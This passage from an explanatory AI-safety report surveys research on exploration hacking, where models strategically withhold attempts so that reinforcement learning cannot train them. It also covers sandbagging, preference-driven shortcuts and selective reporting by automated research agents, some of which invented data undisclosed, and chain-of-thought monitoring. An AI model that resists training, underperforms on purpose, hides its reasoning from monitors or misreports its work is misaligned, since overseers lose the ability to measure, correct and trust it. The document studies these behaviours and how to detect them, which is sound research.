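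The speaker in this argument can be honest and follow a simple procedure that the listener understands completely. But a Bayesian who believes a hypothesis must already believe everything it implies, including claims the speaker won't make for a million years. Real bounded reasoners can know the speaker's procedure without having worked out all its consequences, which ordinary Bayesian probability cannot represent.

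*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023) raises a more practical difficulty with this theorem. News sources fall into two camps, each reporting the facts that suit it, and readers don't know how reliable each source is. Readers persuaded by one camp will then find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. To correct for the filtering, readers need to know which sources to trust, but which ones they trust depends on what they already believe.

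### A reasoner with limits on its beliefs

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes Sam Eisenstat's method for stopping the troll from pushing a probability without limit. The reasoner imagines building a list of sentences by drawing them one at a time at random from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a nonzero probability. The reasoner skips any sentence that contradicts those already on the list by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of x is the chance that x ever appears on the list.

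When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner conditions on nature having announced it at that point in the sequence, and then considers the next draw. As long as the announcements so far don't settle x, the next one could be x itself, with a probability of at least μ(x). It could equally be the negation of x. After n announcements, the probability of x therefore satisfies

$$\mu(x)\;\le\;P_n(x)\;\le\;1-\mu(\neg x)$$

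Suppose μ gives both x and its negation a 5% chance. Ten chosen proofs lowered the earlier reasoner's probability for x to 0.1%, but no number of proofs can lower this reasoner's probability below 5% unless they settle x. This reasoner can still consider x less likely after seeing "x implies t", because a later announcement that t is false would rule out x. But the chance that nature announces x next never falls below 5%.

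Eisenstat's reasoner also settles on the same final probabilities whatever the order of the proofs. For any margin of error, some finite set of sentences is large enough that nature will almost certainly announce x or its negation before it announces any sentence outside the set. Eventually the proofs will have revealed all the logical connections within that set that they ever will. After that, further proofs change the probability of x by less than the margin.

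The limits protect the principal less well when her decision depends only on crossing a threshold. In the software review, she ships at 60%, well within the 5% to 95% range, so the limits alone don't stop the reviewer from choosing proofs that get a faulty update shipped.

Another objection is that, at any fixed level, the protection covers only finitely many sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1% or more. To guarantee that a claim stays between 1% and 99%, μ must give at least 1% to both the claim and its negation, so it can do this for at most 50 claims. In a long series of software updates, the guaranteed limits for "update n is sound" must eventually get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. This is awkward because nothing about the later updates justifies giving them less protection.

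Eisenstat's reasoner also has an unrealistic model of nature. It treats announcements as random draws, although a theorem follows from the axioms whether or not anyone announces it. However one-sided the proofs have been so far, the reasoner expects the next sentence to come from the same distribution, excluding sentences it can rule out. Unlike mathematicians, it doesn't learn from patterns in what has been proved.

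Appel tries to add this ability in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018). His reasoner keeps a pool of small programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit. When it simulates the next announcement, it picks a sentence and has the programs vote on whether that sentence or its negation comes next. It then removes the programs that voted for the losing side. As real proofs come in, programs that match the true pattern should stay in the pool and gain influence.

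The proposal is unfinished. Appel argues only informally that the reasoner would learn the true patterns, and he later found a problem with rules that enforce consistency. Such a rule can end up rejecting both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner would then expect the rule to stop applying eventually, even if it has held so far.

### Responding to proofs in another way

The troll relies on the reasoner updating on proofs by Bayes's rule. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, a follow-up from June 2016, Demski reconsiders why he required this. He had thought that an agent could trust its future self only if that self conditioned on each new proof. Otherwise, the two would apparently disagree about which plans were good.

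He now separates two kinds of trust. In the first, the agent's future beliefs must equal its present beliefs conditional on the proofs it will see. In the second, the agent would adopt its future self's probability for a claim if it knew that probability. The second kind is enough for the agent to endorse its future self's plans. It implies the first kind only if the agent can predict exactly how it will respond to each proof. A bounded agent often can't, because its response may depend on long computations it hasn't yet done.

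An agent can therefore trust its future judgement without committing to the updates that the troll exploits. Logical inductors also don't use Bayes's rule to update on proofs, and their long-run guarantees hold regardless of the order of the proofs.

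## Withholding exploration during reinforcement learning

Demski's troll influenced a reasoner by choosing which proofs to show it. A language model can similarly influence its own training, because reinforcement learning can only reward or penalize what the model tries.

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate a fixed set of worked examples supplied by developers. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts, so training can't reinforce an approach the model never tries, however well that approach would have scored.

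The guarantee that Oesterheld and colleagues proved for their rational agents doesn't apply to language models, because the usual training doesn't force a model to try promising alternatives. A developer can therefore set a software reviewer's reward equal to the principal's payoff and still never teach it to run the test.

### When every attempt earns the same reward

A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. An attempt with reward R<sub>i</sub> gets the "advantage"

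$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon}$$

where μ<sub>R</sub> is the group's average reward, σ<sub>R</sub> is the standard deviation of its rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself.

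Suppose a developer trains the software reviewer this way on an update that has the fault. The reviewer makes eight attempts, and the reward for each is the principal's payoff. If seven attempts skip the test and ship the code, they get −3 each, while the one that runs the test gets 0. The average is −2.625, so the attempt with the test has a positive advantage and training makes testing more likely. If all eight skip the test and ship the code, each reward equals the average of −3, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the repeated mistake.

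If the model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, a group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The table shows this probability for groups of eight.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Average number of groups per such group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 2 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,250 |

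A low success rate delays learning but may not prevent it. At a rate of 0.1%, a training run of 10,000 groups would still include about 80 with a success, and each of those would tend to raise the rate. To prevent learning throughout a long run, a model would have to avoid success almost perfectly.

### Defining exploration hacking

*Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a scheming AI that gives very low probability to actions that would perform well, so that training never samples and reinforces them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the behaviour more broadly as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result.

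They also give a formal definition. Let Π\* be the set of policies that the developer hopes training will reach, where a policy is a way of responding to prompts. For each prompt x, the target attempts are those that some policy in Π\* would produce with at least a probability α:

$$\mathcal T^*(x)=\Big\{\tau:\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi^*}\pi(\tau\mid x)\ge\alpha\Big\}$$

A model whose policy is outside Π\* is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

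- **Systematic under-sampling.** On a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the model makes target attempts so rarely that training gets almost no signal towards them.
- **Latent capability.** The model is able to make such attempts. Either it makes them in response to a similar prompt, or a small change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would lead it to make them.

Neither condition requires intent. A model that always fails under one wording of a task and succeeds under another would meet both, even if the failure were an accident of its earlier training. Distinguishing strategy from accident requires evidence about the model's reasoning or about how its behaviour changes with its circumstances. The same kind of evidence was needed to distinguish the loyal reviewer from the selective one, since both skipped a test.

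Jang and colleagues list five things that deliberate exploration hacking requires, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. The model recognises that it is in reinforcement learning and that the scores will change its future behaviour.
2. It tends to reason strategically about its situation.
3. It can work out a plan that would influence the training.
4. It acts on the plan consistently.
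5. It keeps this up throughout the training and gets the result it planned.

If a model withholds exploration completely, the reward stays flat and the developer may conclude that the model can't learn the task. If it withholds only some exploration, the reward may rise and then level off below what the model could achieve. For example, a model trained to review releases might get better at every check that tends to support a release and never try the ones that tend to prevent it.

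A model might also earn close to the full reward while trying only approaches that fit its own preferences, so that training reinforces those preferences. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as exploration hacking, because the model may fully meet the reward criteria. Jang and colleagues include it, and under their definition exploration hacking can be a way of sandbagging but doesn't have to involve poor performance.

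The distinction matters because developers use reinforcement learning to find out the worst a model could do. If a dangerous ability doesn't appear even after training, they have a stronger case that the model lacks it. Exploration hacking would undermine that case. It could also weaken oversight. Greenblatt considers a case in which developers train AI critics to find flaws in another system's work, but the critics almost never point out the flaws that would be useful to know about.

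### Models that resisted training

Jang and colleagues tested whether a language model can resist reinforcement learning. They trained versions of the open model Qwen3-14B to underperform on chosen tasks, then tried to recover the lost performance with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The experiments needed controls to show that a failure to recover came from the model and not from a faulty training procedure. Some applied the same procedure to the original model. Others used an altered model that underperformed only when the prompt contained a cue associated with safety evaluations, and compared its progress with and without the cue. Good performance without the cue also showed that the model still had the ability.

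| Task | Source of the underperformance | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming graphics chips | Instructions in the prompt | Recovered fully within 100 steps |
| Programming graphics chips | Training | Stayed well below the original level for over 500 steps |
| Multiple-choice science test | Training, first version | Rose from 25% (chance) to over 50% |
| Multiple-choice science test | Training, second version | Stayed flat |
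| General programming, with the cue | Lighter training | Rose to two or three times its starting level |
| General programming, with the cue | Heavier training | Training curve stayed flat |
| Science test with a search tool, with the cue | Training | Accuracy fell |

The difference between the two versions on the multiple-choice test follows from the GRPO formula. The first version's attempts at the same question often earned different rewards, so training could reinforce the better ones, while the second version's attempts were more uniform. Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of eight attempts instead of four. The second version still stayed near chance for long periods in most runs, but in one it recovered after about 500 steps.

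The programming results were more gradual because each problem came with several tests. Two faulty programs can pass different numbers of tests and so receive different rewards. Jang and colleagues conclude that developers can make exploration hacking harder by using graded rewards instead of pass-or-fail ones.

On general programming tasks, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases. The altered model did about as well without the cue, but passed only about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning still improved the altered model despite the heavier training. On tasks held out from training, its score rose by about as many percentage points with the cue as without it, but with the cue it remained far below its real ability.

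The science test with a search tool gave the most striking result, because the model got worse on questions with the cue even though training rewarded accuracy. It improved on the same kind of question without the cue, so it was learning selectively. But it hid less ability than in the programming experiment. Its accuracy with the cue was 80% before any attempt to recover the hidden ability, compared with 98% for the control after reinforcement learning.

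Learning to underperform had limited effects on other tasks. Scores on a general-knowledge test did not change, but scores on school-level mathematics fell, which the researchers attribute to the style of reasoning the model picked up. The model's wording also became more varied, both within and between attempts at the same task. A developer who checked only for varied text could therefore miss a model that was avoiding successful attempts.

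These experiments show that a model can resist training, but not that one would start doing so on its own. The researchers deliberately created the resistance, and say that making it reliable took careful design and many rounds of adjustment. Models that were only instructed to underperform were much less stable. On general programming, they started at 5% to 11% correct, reached 17% to 21% within 150 steps, and were still improving.

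All the attempts at recovery used one implementation of GRPO and one family of models. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking*, an earlier post by the same group, suggests that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), may be harder to resist. PPO compares rewards with the estimates of a separately trained network, so a model can't lower the standard of comparison just by failing every attempt in a group. The group has not tested this. If the model never succeeded, PPO would still have no successful attempts to reinforce.

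### Detecting the resistance

Jang and colleagues tested whether another language model could detect the underperformance. The monitor, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, scored each attempt for how suspicious it looked. For comparison, it also scored attempts by smaller Qwen3 models that did badly because they were less capable.

On general programming, the monitor reliably distinguished the altered model from the weaker ones, whether or not it could read the chain of thought. It did slightly worse with only general instructions about what to look for. On the science test with a search tool, a monitor that saw only the model's actions and final answer worked with detailed instructions but was unreliable with general ones. A developer who doesn't know what form the underperformance will take may therefore need a monitor that can read the chain of thought.

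Access to the chains of thought was unusually informative here because the altered models wrote openly in them about their plans to underperform. Jang and colleagues warn that future models might hide such reasoning or carry out a strategy without putting it into words. The monitors also had flawed work to judge, which they might not have if a reviewer left out an inquiry but did everything else well.

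Adding random noise to the weights gave a second sign of the resistance, which differed between tasks. On general programming, a moderate amount of noise temporarily improved performance with the cue, while performance without the cue declined steadily. On the science test, performance with the cue did not improve, and it collapsed at a lower level of noise than performance without the cue. Jang and colleagues caution that their narrow training method may have made the behaviour especially fragile.

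### Supplying the missing attempts

Supervised training on good examples quickly reversed the underperformance, because the examples contained what the model had been avoiding. On the science test with a search tool, accuracy with the cue rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps. The same training brought performance on a second science test back to the original model's level within 60 steps. On general programming, the version with lighter training recovered in about 80 steps and the one with heavier training in about 100.

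The programming examples came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that the researchers treated as trustworthy. They kept the half of its solutions that passed the most tests, about 5,000 examples. The cue did not affect the smaller model, so a developer could have used this method without knowing the cue.

The method depends on having suitable examples. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, belonged to the same family as the altered model and was reasonably good at the tasks. A much weaker teacher would provide fewer good solutions. And developers often use reinforcement learning because they want a model to discover solutions that nobody can yet demonstrate.

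Greenblatt argues that training a model on even a few examples of behaviour it withholds might do much to stop the withholding. If training on one such behaviour makes the model less inclined to withhold others, it will begin trying some of them, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen those that earn reward. To prevent this, the model would have to learn the first behaviour without becoming more willing to try the others. It would also have to withhold them very reliably, because each lapse could expose more of what it was hiding.

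The evidence for such a cascade is mixed. Greenblatt cites earlier experiments with "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Training on good demonstrations usually restored their performance, even on tasks somewhat different from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also worked, but needed enough data that Greenblatt counts the result as some evidence against a rapid cascade. Those models probably didn't understand that they were underperforming, so they may be a poor guide to a model that underperforms on purpose.

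A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that human examples can force a model to explore only up to about human level, so it could still hold back anything better. Greenblatt replied that the model would have to be very confident that no human had demonstrated the behaviour it was avoiding. Another reader asked why a model wouldn't accept a 5% risk if trying the behaviour would make it lose its present values. Greenblatt answered that the risks add up across many such behaviours. If 20 behaviours each have an independent 5% chance of appearing in the examples, the chance that at least one appears is 64%.

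This argument is weaker for a model that withholds only one kind of inquiry, because it takes only one such risk. The developer would have to know that this inquiry was worth making in order to include it in the examples.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025) is similarly divided on sandbagging in general. It suggests that developers can easily train models out of sandbagging in some domains but have little hope of preventing it in others, though the overall risk is substantially lower if they apply countermeasures carefully.

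### Frontier models without special training

Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models, the most capable models from the leading developers, without training them to underperform. They told each model that it was in reinforcement learning and varied how much more help they gave it. With minimal information, they told the model only that its answers would lead to weight updates. With partial information, they also encouraged it to think about the implications of controlling its own exploration. With full information, they gave it the strategy as well.

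One set of tests used science questions. In another, the models received a persona that regarded AI safety measures as obstacles to progress, then had to choose the best of four programs for filtering harmful content. In a separate experiment, the models had a neutral prompt and could find out about the training by reading files.

Another language model judged the responses. It counted a response as exploration hacking only if the tested model believed it was in training, knew the right answer, and deliberately withheld it mainly to avoid an update to its weights. The table shows the average rates.

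| How the models learned about the training | Minimal information | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, first science test | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Prompt, second science test | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prompt, choice of filter with a persona | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Files, second science test | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

The highest rates in the first three rows are hard to interpret because the full prompt told the models to underperform on certain topics, so some models may simply have been following instructions. A longer description of the persona also lowered the full-information rate from 13.8% to 4.0%, apparently because more models stopped believing the training was real.

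Most of the models that deliberately gave poor answers did so for safety reasons, such as avoiding harmful information. Such reasons could lead to exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues point out that developers train models both to reason strategically and to refuse dangerous requests. A model with both traits might resist an attempt to bring out a dangerous ability, even though its developer needs to measure it.

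On the second science test, the rate with minimal information was 0.0% when the prompt described the training and 17.9% when the models could discover it in files. Jang and colleagues suggest that models may respond more readily to information they find themselves. But the files also contained details missing from the prompts, such as a pass mark of 70%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discovery.

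Two models also account for much of the higher rate. The researchers ran each of 12 models 20 times per condition, so 17.9% is 43 of 240 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 accounted for 16 of those 43, which is 80% of its own runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was between 40% and 85% in every condition, so it accounted for at least eight more. The other ten models together accounted for at most 19, out of 200 runs.

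Other models considered the strategy but seldom acted on it. When the files contained full information, Claude Opus 4.5 read them in 65% of runs and reasoned strategically about the training in 45%, but deliberately underperformed in only 5%. Jang and colleagues conclude that frontier models already have the reasoning ability for exploration hacking, and that the main thing they lack is the tendency to use it.

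The audit measured individual responses and did not train the models with reinforcement learning, where they would need to be far more consistent. Suppose a model deliberately failed on 85% of its attempts at a question it could answer, independently each time. About 73% of groups of eight attempts would still contain a correct answer for training to reinforce.

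## Cutting reasoning short and choosing convenient lines of work

Exploration hacking changes what a model learns from training. A model can also deliberately hold back on a single task, which affects only that task's result. This is called sandbagging. The model can work out the right answer and give a wrong one, or it can skip the work that would have led to the right answer. For example, a model reviewing software could run a test, find a fault and still report that the code is sound. It could also skip the test, so that it never finds out whether the code has a fault.

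To catch hidden answers, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to check whether people are exaggerating an impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions gets about 25 right, and has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting 10 or fewer. A person who scores 10 has therefore almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

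The method can't detect skipped work, because someone who answers without reading the questions also gets about 25 right. Small models told to underperform seem to behave more like someone who hasn't read the questions. According to a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the 12 conditions in the original pilot produced a score significantly below chance. One model, Llama-3-8B, followed the instruction by choosing answers mainly by their position in the list.

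If an AI reviewer never ran its test, the result doesn't exist in its notes, its memory or its internal state. A developer may be able to make it run the test later, but that would produce the result for the first time. The reviewer's behaviour may not even show whether it can do the work. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that no evaluator who sees only behaviour can distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly.

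### Evidence that models do less

Much of the evidence comes from models that researchers prompted to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier work on ape language, describes two such experiments. In one, the instructions told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In the other, the experimenters gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics and warned it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

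How well this works depends on the prompt and the task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an automatically optimised prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's score on arithmetic from 97.8% to 4%, while prompts written by hand had almost no effect. On programming tasks, models sometimes wrote that they would underperform and then produced correct code.

*Propensities Please* (2026) also gives the model a motive. Its prompt sets the goal of helping as many users as possible, warns that the model will be modified if it scores high on a test of dangerous abilities, and tells it to underperform covertly. The design shows whether a model is inclined to sandbag once it believes that oversight works, not whether it is sandbagging on any particular test. The altered models that resisted reinforcement learning are a different case, because Jang and colleagues had trained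 them to underperform.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, would reduce their effort without being asked to. Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and the researchers used these choices to rank its preferences. It then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the main comparison, the sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. AI judges that couldn't see the stated outcome compared pairs of entries by the same model.

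| Entries compared | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging strong effort, against the same prompt without it | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could improve their work when urged to, but they did not do detectably better when good work could lead to an outcome they preferred. They wrote worse entries for harmful causes, most clearly in the grant abstracts, where those for harmful causes won only 29.9% of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging. They had removed outright refusals, but they had also picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping. The weaker entries may therefore be partial refusals rather than part of a plan, though either way the user gets worse work than the model could have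 done.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did find that preferences affected how long models kept working. Models were asked for the most accurate possible estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. A note added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. The threshold was the median of the model's estimates without the note, so a model that ignored the note would give an estimate that led to the good donation half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

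Part of the explanation may be when the models stopped reasoning. Most of them reasoned for longer, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the bad side. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 ended on the opposite side in 8% of the runs that began on the good side and 48% of the runs that began on the bad side. If the bet had no influence, these two rates would be the same, because each side of the threshold was the good one in half of the runs.

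This resembles the reviewer that stopped checking after a clean result and continued after a bad one, but that reviewer's final figure was correct given the checks it had run, whereas these models' estimates were biased. The models favoured the good cause without being told to. The bias didn't depend on charity either, since it was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

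In a smaller, exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always returned an error, then counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The models tended to try more often for recipients they had rated favourably. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding runs where the model refused to send the money.

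These findings can be reconciled with the null result on writing, because Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of finished texts and tested mostly different models. They also report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model's preferences may influence when it stops and what it agrees to do more than how well it does the work. If so, tests that score only finished work will miss much of the effect.

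Preferences can also influence which questions a model takes up. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, even when that answer would have been helpful. A reviewer with this habit might avoid the tests most likely to bring bad news, even if it had no plan to influence the release.

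Developers report little sandbagging in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 states that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no instances. This is useful evidence against open or frequent sandbagging, but a test that a model quietly left out would be harder for a monitor to notice than a wrong answer. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists an evaluation of sandbagging in research among its tests of Claude Opus 4's ability to commit sabotage, and says the company lacked high confidence that it had brought out the model's full ability.

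### Ordinary reasons for doing less

A model may do less because someone set a limit. Many developers let users choose how much a model reasons. All Things How, a technology website, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, at the lowest effort setting and 55.4% at the second highest. Someone who didn't know the setting could see the 12-point gap and wrongly conclude that the model was hiding its ability when it scored lower.

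Training can also cut reasoning short, as it did when De Sabbata and colleagues penalised long chains of thought. If the penalty is too strong, a model could skip useful checks on every task, regardless of whom the result would help or harm.

AI agents with a tight limit on turns drop optional work first. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents had their own tasks and could also do favours for other agents. They did the favour 86% of the time with 15 turns per task and 43% of the time with eight. With four turns they never did it, although they still completed 98% of their own tasks. Explicitly instructing them to help when possible raised the four-turn rate to 87%, so they could have helped within the limit but had chosen not to. A reviewer with few turns might skip an extra security check in the same way.

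Some agents are also bad at deciding when to stop or change approach. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents judged search results useless but became no more likely to abandon the search as useless results accumulated. One model, Qwen3-8B, stopped too soon when told it could answer without evidence. It answered before receiving any real result on 55% of the questions where the search tool would have started working after three failures. A rule that disabled the failing tool after five useless results made the decision to abandon the search depend more on the evidence.

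Giving up early on a very hard problem can be the right decision. If another hour of reasoning would barely raise the chance of a solution, it may not be worthwhile. So a loyal agent could spend less effort on the hardest problems than on moderately hard ones.

Models may dislike certain work. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that they chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. This preference is about the work itself, not its consequences, but it could still leave a dull but important check undone.

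### Varying the consequences

None of these causes depends on whether the model likes what a result would lead to. A tester can therefore give a model the same task several times, vary only the stated consequences, and see whether its effort changes.

The stated consequences must not change how useful the work is to the principal. A loyal reviewer should check more carefully if a fault could kill people, so extra care there would not be a sign of other aims. The tester could instead say that the income from a release will go to one of two charities, where the model prefers one and the principal has no preference.

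Suppose a tester plants faults in some of the updates and records how many the reviewer finds, how long it reasons and how many tests it runs. As a control, the reviewer also translates unrelated documents, given the same statements about the charities. The numbers in this table are invented. In each cell, the first figure is for when the reviewer's preferred charity would benefit from a release, and the second is for when the other charity would.

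| Reviewer | Planted faults reported | Reasoning tokens per update | Tests per update | Accuracy on translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, with an ample budget | 80% / 80% | 3,000 / 3,000 | 4 / 4 | 90% / 90% |
| Loyal, with a tight budget | 55% / 55% | 1,500 / 1,500 | 2 / 2 | 80% / 80% |
| Hides some of the faults it finds | 55% / 80% | 3,000 / 3,000 | 4 / 4 | 90% / 90% |
| Skips tests to get the release approved | 55% / 80% | 1,500 / 3,000 | 2 / 4 | 90% / 90% |

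A tester who only knew that a reviewer had reported 55% of the faults couldn't tell the last three apart. The tight budget lowers both figures in each cell, while sandbagging makes them differ. Reasoning length and the number of tests help the tester judge whether the reviewer hid its findings or never did the work. If the translations also got worse whenever the preferred charity would benefit, the statement might be distracting the model in general.

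With 200 faulty updates under each statement, and assuming the runs are independent, a fall from 80% to 55% is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester would need about 1,100 faulty updates under each statement to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 75%.

The tester should also check that a change in effort would show up in the task's results, as Zhou and Ackerman did by urging the models to try harder. Without that comparison, their 51.2% could have meant that extra effort made no visible difference to the texts.

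Reasoning length is easy to misread on its own. In the donation bet, longer reasoning was correlated with less bias in most models. This doesn't show that thinking longer made them more objective, since an unwelcome first estimate led both to longer reasoning and to less favourable final answers. But Betley and colleagues also raised the effort setting directly, and that did reduce the bias, so extra reasoning may help.

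A model that recognises the test may behave differently. When Betley and colleagues added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost every model they tried, and nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7. A negative result may also mean that the tester varied something that doesn't affect the model's work, even though other things would. A positive result shows that the consequences influenced the model's work on average, but not which runs they influenced or whether the model planned the difference.

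### Choosing what to study and report

An automated research system has many chances to do convenient work, because it chooses which experiments to run and which results to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can take a machine-learning study from an idea to a finished paper. The researchers invented a classification task so that it could not have been in the training data of the systems' language models.

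In one experiment, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets and asked it to choose four. The datasets had random names that hid how difficult they were. In 1,000 runs per system, the list also included the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Another 1,000 runs per system left the scores out.

In the 350 plans where The AI Scientist v2 had the scores and named its datasets, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% without the scores. Difficulty had little effect on Agent Laboratory's choices. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a selection, it took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of the list's order. Removing the scores barely changed this.

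The repeated runs show that Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the list when choosing datasets. The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the previous scores, but Luo and colleagues did not establish why. It might have taken a high score as a sign of a reliable dataset. A reader who saw only the finished papers might suspect either system of picking easy datasets to look good.

To find out whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 looked at the test answers during training, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that hadn't seen those labels could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest cheating. Neither system cheated in this way. But one Agent Laboratory run used only part of the data, and another made up a dataset to work faster, according to its log. Neither run's paper disclosed the change.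 The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented data in five runs, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged for results to look better on one than on the other. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the more flattering measure. The systems' choice sometimes depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures, and they sometimes replaced the requested measure with another.

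The researchers found a clearer bias in how the systems chose which experiment to write up. They took five completed experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. Both systems still favoured experiments with high test scores. Selecting this way inflates the reported result even if every number is accurate. For example, suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. On a test of 1,000 questions, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average, so a paper that reports only that method will overstate its accuracy.

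This bias doesn't require the language model to intend anything. The designers gave the selection mechanism access to the test results, and it rewarded good ones. Luo and colleagues similarly attribute the undisclosed shortcuts to internal feedback that favours quick ways to get high performance. The result is selective reporting, but the experiments do not show that either system had an aim of its own.

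Much of this was invisible in the finished papers. When a language model checked for these problems using only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code. Logs can reveal an experiment that a system ran but left out, or a dataset it considered and rejected, but they help much less with an experiment the system never considered.

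A system can also be selective about other people's research. Betley and colleagues had a user who was considering a better-paid but duller job ask for papers on how much it matters that a job is interesting. The Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, their developer, than when the user already worked there. Claude Fable 5 also brought up one paper, used to argue that people can reshape a dull job, more or less often depending on which companies the question mentioned. Every paper in such an answer could be real and relevant, and the user might notice the slant only by asking again with the companies swapped.

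## What a written chain of thought shows and omits

Logs helped Luo and colleagues' checker. The closest thing to a log of a language model's thinking is its written chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second AI system reads this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Developers of the most capable models already do this.

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can use what it can observe to predict a given property of a model's behaviour. In the software review, the monitor would need to predict whether the reviewer left out a test because the result might have stopped the release.

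A chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's computation. To produce each token, the model runs its whole network once, in a step called a forward pass, and none of that calculation appears in the text. A model may reach an answer within a few forward passes and then write out reasons that had little influence on it.

### The argument from necessity

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for trusting the text anyway. A forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, so a model has to do a task that needs more in stages, building on what it has already written. If a model can't form a harmful plan without writing out intermediate steps, the planning should appear in the text.

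*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) presents a two-part safety argument. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning in the chain.

The first part is hard to establish. A tester may overestimate what the model can do without a chain of thought, because the model can put its working into its reply instead. They may also underestimate it, because some models do better when they can produce meaningless filler tokens, which give them extra forward passes. Schulz adds that the developer needs a separate argument for any route by which a model could do harm without readable reasoning.

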